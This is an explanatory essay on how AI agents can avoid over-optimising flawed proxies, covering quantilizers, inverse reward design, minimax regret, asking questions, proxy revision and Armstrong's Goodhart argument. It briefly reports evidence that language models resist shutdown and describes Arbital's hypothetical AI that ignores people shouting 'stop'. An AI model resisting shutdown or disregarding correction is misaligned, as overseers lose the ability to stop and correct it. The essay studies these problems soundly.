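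Small risks can add up over repeated use. With a risk of one in ten thousand each time, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 uses is 63%, compared with 1% for the ordinary behaviour the quantilizer is based on. The risk can grow even more when separate decisions build on each other. Suppose a disaster requires three particular steps in a row, and people take each of them one time in a hundred, so the whole sequence has a chance of one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses one step at a time could take all three with certainty if the proxy scored each of them highest. Choosing among complete plans would limit the risk to one in ten thousand, but would require a base distribution over those plans.

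## How the program can stay uncertain and ask

Quantilizers and penalties limit how hard a program optimises its proxy, but they don't change the proxy. The program could instead treat the proxy as evidence about what the principal wants. Shrinkage similarly treats a hotel's score as a noisy estimate of its value, but here the program is uncertain about the utility function itself. It can therefore detect when an instruction doesn't cover the current case, and then act cautiously or ask.

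### What an instruction is evidence for

Suppose the traveller asked for the cheapest ticket while thinking of ordinary trips, where every layover lasts two or three hours. Someone who hates overnight layovers and someone who doesn't mind them could both give that instruction. It is therefore good evidence that the traveller wants a low fare, but not evidence of how they feel about overnight layovers.

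Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turn this idea into a formula. They assume that a designer writes the proxy with certain known situations in mind, and is more likely to write a given proxy if it leads to high true utility in those situations. The program then reasons backwards with Bayes' rule. For any possible set of true weights w,

P(w given the proxy) ∝ P(w) × e^(β w·φ) / Z(w)

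P(w) is the probability of those weights before the program saw the proxy. φ lists how much of each feature the proxy's behaviour produces in the known situations, so w·φ is the utility of that behaviour if w is right. β is how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every proxy the designer could have written, which stops a set of weights from becoming more probable just because it gives every proxy's behaviour a high utility.

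For example, a robot has to reach a target. On the map the designer has in mind, the direct route is 6 squares long, 4 of them grass, while a detour on dirt is 10 squares long. Each square loses the robot 1 point for time. The designer either minds grass, in which case each square of it loses 2 more points, or doesn't, and the robot starts by giving each possibility a probability of 1/2. The designer can write "avoid grass" or "ignore grass".

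1. The robot works out what each proxy would make it do. "Avoid grass" leads to the detour and "ignore grass" to the direct route.
2. It scores both routes under each possibility. The detour is worth −10 either way. The direct route is worth −14 if the designer minds grass and −6 if not.
3. With β = 0.5, a designer who minds grass writes "avoid grass" 88% of the time, and one who doesn't mind writes it 12% of the time.
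4. The designer wrote "avoid grass", so the probability that they mind it rises from 50% to 88%.

Now suppose the robot meets lava. Neither route on the original map crossed any, so the weight on lava cancels out of the calculation, and every possible weight is as likely as before. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the candidates for the true function can include ones the designer could not have written. The robot can therefore consider that lava might carry a penalty, even if the designer had no way to express one.

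A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava can still drive into it. Suppose each square is worth −1, and a lava square is equally likely to add −10, 0 or +10 to that. The robot can take a direct route of 6 squares, two of them lava, or a safe detour of 10 squares. Lava adds zero on average, so the direct route has an expected utility of −6 and the detour −10. A robot that maximises expected utility therefore takes the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route that does best under the worst plausible weights. The direct route could be worth −26, so the robot takes the detour.

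### The terrain experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps. The known map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the new one was lava. They compared how often the robot touched lava with how often a robot that took its proxy literally did.

In the easier versions, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, and the method reliably avoided lava. In one of these versions, which tested a different failure, two sensors always agreed on the known map, but on the new map lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. The literal robot could drive to the lava as if it were the target. The uncertain robot took into account that its instructions would have worked equally well with either sensor, so it went to the target that both sensors identified.

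The harder versions had no indicator for lava. The robot saw only 50 numbers for each square, and the simulated designer had built the proxy from examples of dirt, grass and the target. If the proxy scored those numbers directly, the results were much like those in the easier versions. If the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, both robots did much worse. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The uncertain robot had a harder inference to make because it had to reason from behaviour planned on terrain the classifier had already labelled.

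This is impressive given that the robot's designer hadn't considered lava, but the designers were simulated, and their mistakes followed the model that the robot assumed. A real person who writes "cheapest" may not be thinking of any particular set of tickets, so the agent would have to guess which situations they had in mind. The method also considers only weighted sums of features, so it can't find the true utility if no weighted sum of the available features matches it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its colour values, where probably no weighted sum would come close.

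Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Its choices also depend on where each possible utility function puts its zero, which is normally arbitrary. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting the zero at the average features of the known map, which in effect makes the robot fall back on familiar behaviour. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to fixing a bad proxy.

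### Minimax regret

A less pessimistic rule uses regret, which is how far an option falls short of the best one available under the same utility function. An option's *maximum regret* is its largest regret under any function the program still considers possible, and the *minimax-regret* choice is the option with the lowest maximum regret. Adding a constant to one of the possible functions doesn't change any option's regret, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested the rule, without endorsing it, for uncertainty about the state of the world. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) applies it to a program's uncertainty about its user's preferences.

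Suppose the flight agent knows only that an hour is worth either $5 or $30 to the traveller. The cost of a flight is its fare plus the dollar value of the time it takes.

| Ticket | Cost at $5 an hour | Cost at $30 an hour | Regret at $5 | Regret at $30 | Maximum regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: $700, 40 hours | 900 | 1,900 | 0 | 260 | 260 |
| B: $850, 30 hours | 1,000 | 1,750 | 100 | 110 | 110 |
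| C: $1,100, 18 hours | 1,190 | 1,640 | 290 | 0 | 290 |

The agent buys ticket B, and the traveller loses at most $110 compared with the right ticket. A worst-case rule would buy C because its cost can't exceed $1,640, even though buying it could waste $290. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) extends minimax regret to programs that take many steps, and criticises worst-case planning for this kind of excessive caution.

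Minimax regret can also be too cautious. If the agent were 90% sure that an hour is worth $30, ticket B would lose the traveller $109 on average and ticket C only $29, but minimax regret would still choose B because it ignores probabilities. Boutilier and colleagues reply that good probabilities for a whole population's utility functions are hard to find, while upper and lower limits are much easier. They add that clients who use such software for procurement want a guarantee that they aren't missing savings, which a good average doesn't provide.

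A stranger problem is that adding an option the agent doesn't choose can change its choice between two others. Suppose a fourth ticket costs $300 and takes 80 hours. It would be the best ticket if time were worth $5 an hour, so it raises B's maximum regret to $300 but leaves A's at $260, and the agent now buys A. An airline could presumably list a few very cheap, very slow tickets to steer agents towards the ones it wants to sell.

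### Choosing the next question

If a possible loss of $110 is too much, the agent can ask the traveller a question. Suppose an hour could be worth any amount from $5 to $30. The maximum regrets stay the same, because each ticket's regret is highest at one end of the range. Ticket B's regret is highest when C would have been the better choice. The two tickets differ in fare and hours, and only the value of an hour is unknown, so the agent should ask about that. It splits the range in half, at $17.50 an hour, by asking whether the traveller would pay $175 to save ten hours.

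The agent chose ticket B only as a hedge, so it no longer needs B once the question is answered. If the answer is yes, it switches to C, with a maximum regret of $40. If the answer is no, it switches to A, with a maximum regret of $25.

Boutilier and colleagues call this the *current solution* strategy, since the program asks only about things that separate its current choice from the strongest alternative. They compared it with asking about whatever the program knows least about. The second strategy has better theoretical guarantees but did much worse in practice, because it wastes questions. For example, the program might ask how much the traveller values a hot meal when every ticket includes one.

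In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) tested the strategy on a car rental problem with 26 attributes and about 61 billion possible configurations. The utility function had 378 unknown numbers. Fewer than 40 questions, each about only a few attributes, cut the minimax regret from 0.30 to 0.05. Getting it to zero also required questions about complete cars, which are harder to answer. The users were simulated and never contradicted themselves, so real people would probably need more questions.

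The strategy works quickly because it doesn't try to learn the whole utility function, but this limits what the program can reuse for other decisions. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that low regret on one set of options doesn't show that the program has learned the person's weights. After a yes in the flight example, an hour could still be worth anything from $17.50 to $30. That uncertainty costs at most $40 on this trip, but if the tickets for the next trip differed by 50 hours, it would amount to $625. The researchers wanted weights they could apply to many transplant policies, so they kept asking questions until they had narrowed down the weights.

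### When a question is worth asking

Each question takes the principal's time, and probabilities help the agent decide whether to ask. If an hour is equally likely to be worth $5 or $30, ticket B loses $105 on average, so a question that reveals which value is right is worth $105. If the agent is 99% sure of $30, buying ticket C loses $2.90 on average, so the agent should probably buy it without asking the traveller.

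An agent that is wrongly 99% sure would make the same calculation and fail to ask when it most needed to. Language models seem prone to this mistake. In 2026 tests by Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, they rarely mentioned that a person's preferences left the answer open. One model that was given the option to answer "not enough information" chose it too often, so telling a model to ask more may just replace too few questions with too many.

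Other recent experiments suggest that a few well-timed questions help a lot. In Anthropic's December 2025 Project Deal, a question that took seconds would have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard, but the rules didn't let agents ask. In the 2026 negotiations run by Pan and colleagues, agents that could consult a user did better than agents with a full description of the user's preferences. The gain was about half as large when the user gave real guidance only at the start, so the later exchanges seem to have mattered as much as the first. But some of the gain may have come from bolder bargaining rather than from information. The user was also another language model, so the experiment didn't test whether a person would tire of answering.

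Questions also help less when the principal has no settled answer, since the agent may then just record whatever its wording suggested.

### Checking the best candidates

Engineers have a similar problem when testing a design is slow. Simulating the airflow over a wing might take a day, so they can't simulate a million wings. In *surrogate-assisted optimisation*, they simulate a few dozen designs and fit a fast model, the surrogate, to the results. They search the surrogate for a promising design, run the full simulation on it, add the result to the data and refit. If the surrogate badly overrates a design, the search will tend to find it, and the simulation will expose the error. Searching hard does much less harm this way, because it leads the engineers to the mistakes that matter and they correct each one before building anything.

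A flight agent could work the same way, with the proxy as the surrogate and the traveller's judgement as the full simulation. Suppose the ten cheapest of 10,000 itineraries all have a two-day layover, and the traveller rejects the cheapest. If the agent only removes that ticket, the traveller has to reject nine more, but one rejection may be enough if the agent asks why and adds layover length to the proxy.

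The difference matters because people are less reliable than a good simulation. Suppose the traveller overlooks a long layover one time in ten. Over ten such tickets, there is a 65% chance that they accept one by mistake. With an agent that learns from the first rejection, the chance is about 10%. Asking for approval is therefore a weaker safeguard than it looks if the program keeps proposing variations on the same bad idea. It is weaker still for consequences that the principal couldn't recognise even after careful study, whereas the engineer can usually check a design by building the wing and flying it.

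### Changing the proxy along the way

A program that acts gradually gives its owner a chance to revise the proxy while it works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied when such revisions are enough to prevent the losses in their model of omitted features. Revisions are never enough if the program may waste resources, because it could destroy a huge amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy. The owner's only safe decision is then to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the program is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted feature only when this frees resources for the features in the proxy.

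Under that assumption, the owner can choose a proxy that is certain to help at first by including the most sensitive features, those where a little more of the budget would do the most good. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement started at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, so the first two were seven times as sensitive as the others. Optimising them helped until all four features reached 5, and using the same proxy after that did harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an owner who keeps updating the proxy gets steady improvement, as long as the program doesn't change the world much between updates.

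The result is stronger if the program must also hold all the omitted features fixed. The process then converges to the best possible outcome, provided the proxy always contains the most sensitive feature and the least sensitive one. The following example shows how the process could go from a different starting point if the owner lets the program maximise each proxy before writing the next.

| Features in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
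| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (start) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| Revenue and well-being | 6.4 | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| Revenue and engagement | 5 | 5 | 3 | 6.4 | 19.4 |
| Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

No proxy here covers more than two of the four features, yet the owner reaches the optimum after three of them.

Neth objects that this assumes the original problem is already solved. The first proxy in the table includes well-being, which the designers had left out because they couldn't measure it. To pick the right pair, the owner must also know every feature's sensitivity, which depends on true utility. An owner who could measure all that might as well maximise true utility directly. Neth also doubts that a program could hold features fixed if nobody can measure them.

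The objection seems right for features that nobody can measure, but many features are just hard to measure. A recommender program needs a number every day, but its owner could survey users' well-being once a year and use the results to decide what the next proxy should include. Neth accepts the general point that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent proxy failure.

### Stopping when things get worse

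Neth proposes a less demanding rule called "chill optimization". The owner builds the best proxy they can and lets the program optimise it. When things start getting worse overall, they stop the program, look for a better proxy and try again. They only need to notice whether their life is improving, without measuring any feature. This resembles early stopping in training, except that the signal to stop is a fall in true utility. The rule doesn't guarantee an improvement, because things may get worse from the first step, but it keeps the program from continuing to optimise a failing proxy.

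The rule works only if the owner notices the decline in time. In the original recommender example, suppose revenue and engagement each rise by 0.5 a month. True utility climbs from 16 to its peak of 20 in month 8. If the owner learns about changes in true utility two months late, it will have slipped to 19.5 by the time they find out. With a four-month delay, it will have fallen back to 16, erasing the whole gain. Changes in users' well-being could easily take longer than that to appear. The rule is useless for the traveller, because the agent makes a single non-refundable purchase.

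The owner also has to work out whether the program is to blame. A recommender's users might be less happy because of a recession, or the program might be helping while something else does more harm.

Finally, the program has to let people switch it off. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He thinks that getting programs to accept shutdown is still probably easier than building an optimal proxy for every situation. That seems fair, since an instruction to stop when told is much shorter than a description of everything people value.

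### When the program stops being uncertain

Arbital's entry on Goodhart's curse presents Yudkowsky's objection to relying on uncertainty. The objection involves three functions. V is what people really value. T is the formal target that the designers gave the program, which they hoped would match V. U is the program's current estimate of T. As the program learns, U gets closer to T, but any gap between T and V remains.

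Suppose a flight agent's designers define its target as whatever ticket the traveller would approve. At first the agent can't predict approval well, so it asks many questions and gives weight to complaints. After a million bookings, it can predict that people will approve almost any cheap ticket if the layover is listed on the second page, so it no longer needs to ask. A traveller who complains during the layover gives it no reason to change, because the target was approval at the time of purchase, which it predicted correctly.

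In Arbital's example, the designers define human values in terms of human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats what people say as evidence about those values, so it listens when someone warns it not to kill the housecat. Later it scans a brain in complete detail and works out that giving people heroin best satisfies the definition. When people shout "stop!", it ignores them, because it already understands what causes the shouts and learns nothing new from them. The definition was wrong from the start, but the AI's ignorance about brains had protected people until then.

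Making the uncertainty permanent doesn't obviously help. If nothing could resolve it, shouting couldn't be evidence either. A program cautious enough never to underestimate its uncertainty might also never act. Its programmers would be tempted to switch off the caution in cases that seem safe, and a hard search would then look for mistakes in their idea of what is safe.

The objection is strongest against a system that can learn all about its target without people's help. An ordinary flight agent learns about its traveller mostly by asking, so it can't do without answers as easily. If T is close to V for every outcome, a program that is certain of T also does little harm. But Yudkowsky is right that uncertainty protects people only if it covers what the program has wrong. The robot on the lava map was safe because its set of possible weights included a penalty for lava.

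### When maximising a proxy is right

Armstrong (2019) argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* that maximising a proxy is sometimes the best a program can do, even when it looks bad. In one example, a robot can spend each turn on a left square or a right one. It thinks there is a 50.1% chance that its principal values turns on the left and a 49.9% chance that they value turns on the right, and it can't find out more. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

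You should want the robot to commit to the square it considers more likely, even though it seems wrong for such a tiny difference to decide everything. Suppose you want it to spend its turns on the right-hand square, and must choose its policy before you know which square it will consider more likely. If it commits, you have an even chance of getting every turn, though you will be annoyed if it goes left. If it goes back and forth, you get less than half of the turns, because it wastes some moving between the squares.

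According to Armstrong, people still fear this behaviour because they know things about their values that the example leaves out, including diminishing returns. A universe with twice as much friendship but no fun is not as good as an ideal one, though it would be if the two values simply added up. Armstrong shows that if each extra turn on a square is worth even slightly less than the one before, the robot will keep returning to both squares.

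In a simple version, a program divides 100 days between two possible goals, and the value of working on a goal is the square root of the days spent on it. If the value were proportional to the days spent, the program would spend no days on the less likely goal.

| Probability given to the right goal | Days spent on it | Share of its maximum value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 49.9% | 49.8 | 71% |
| 30% | 15.5 | 39% |
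| 10% | 1.2 | 11% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 1% |

The result in the first row is a big improvement on getting nothing, but the protection disappears as the right goal becomes less likely. This is a serious limitation because learning methods often favour simple functions, and people's true values are probably complicated. The program must therefore include the right function among its possibilities without penalising it for being complex, which Armstrong considers the hardest of his conditions to meet. It must also average over all the possibilities instead of acting on the likeliest one, put them on a common scale so that an easy goal doesn't take all the effort, and allow for diminishing returns. If it does all this, he thinks, we shouldn't worry too much about Goodhart's law.

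The danger also depends on whether the possible goals conflict. Suppose another square gives 0.7 a turn if the principal values the left and 0.5 if they value the right. Its expected value is 0.60, compared with 0.501 for the left square, so the robot chooses the new square and the principal does fairly well either way. But if the new square instead gives 1.5 if they value the left and −0.1 if they value the right, its expected value is 0.70, and the robot will choose it even though it harms the principal if the less likely goal is the true one.

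*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* also argues that ordinary expected utility maximisation can work if the program accounts for everything its designers know and don't know. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* disagrees, and withdraws its author's earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats even the regressional form of Goodhart's law, where the errors are just noise. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, a later defence of averaging, concedes that the problem will always remain if the designers miss some key variables. This brings the two sides quite close, since Armstrong's result holds if the right function is among the program's possibilities, and Yudkowsky worries that it won't be.

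Armstrong's robot also can't learn more about its goal, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment on the post. Shah thinks that if a program can learn more, settling for maximising the most likely function or the average is almost always worse. Over 100 turns, the robot's expected total is 50.1 if it commits to the left square. If it could spend the first turn asking which square its principal prefers, its expected total would be 99.
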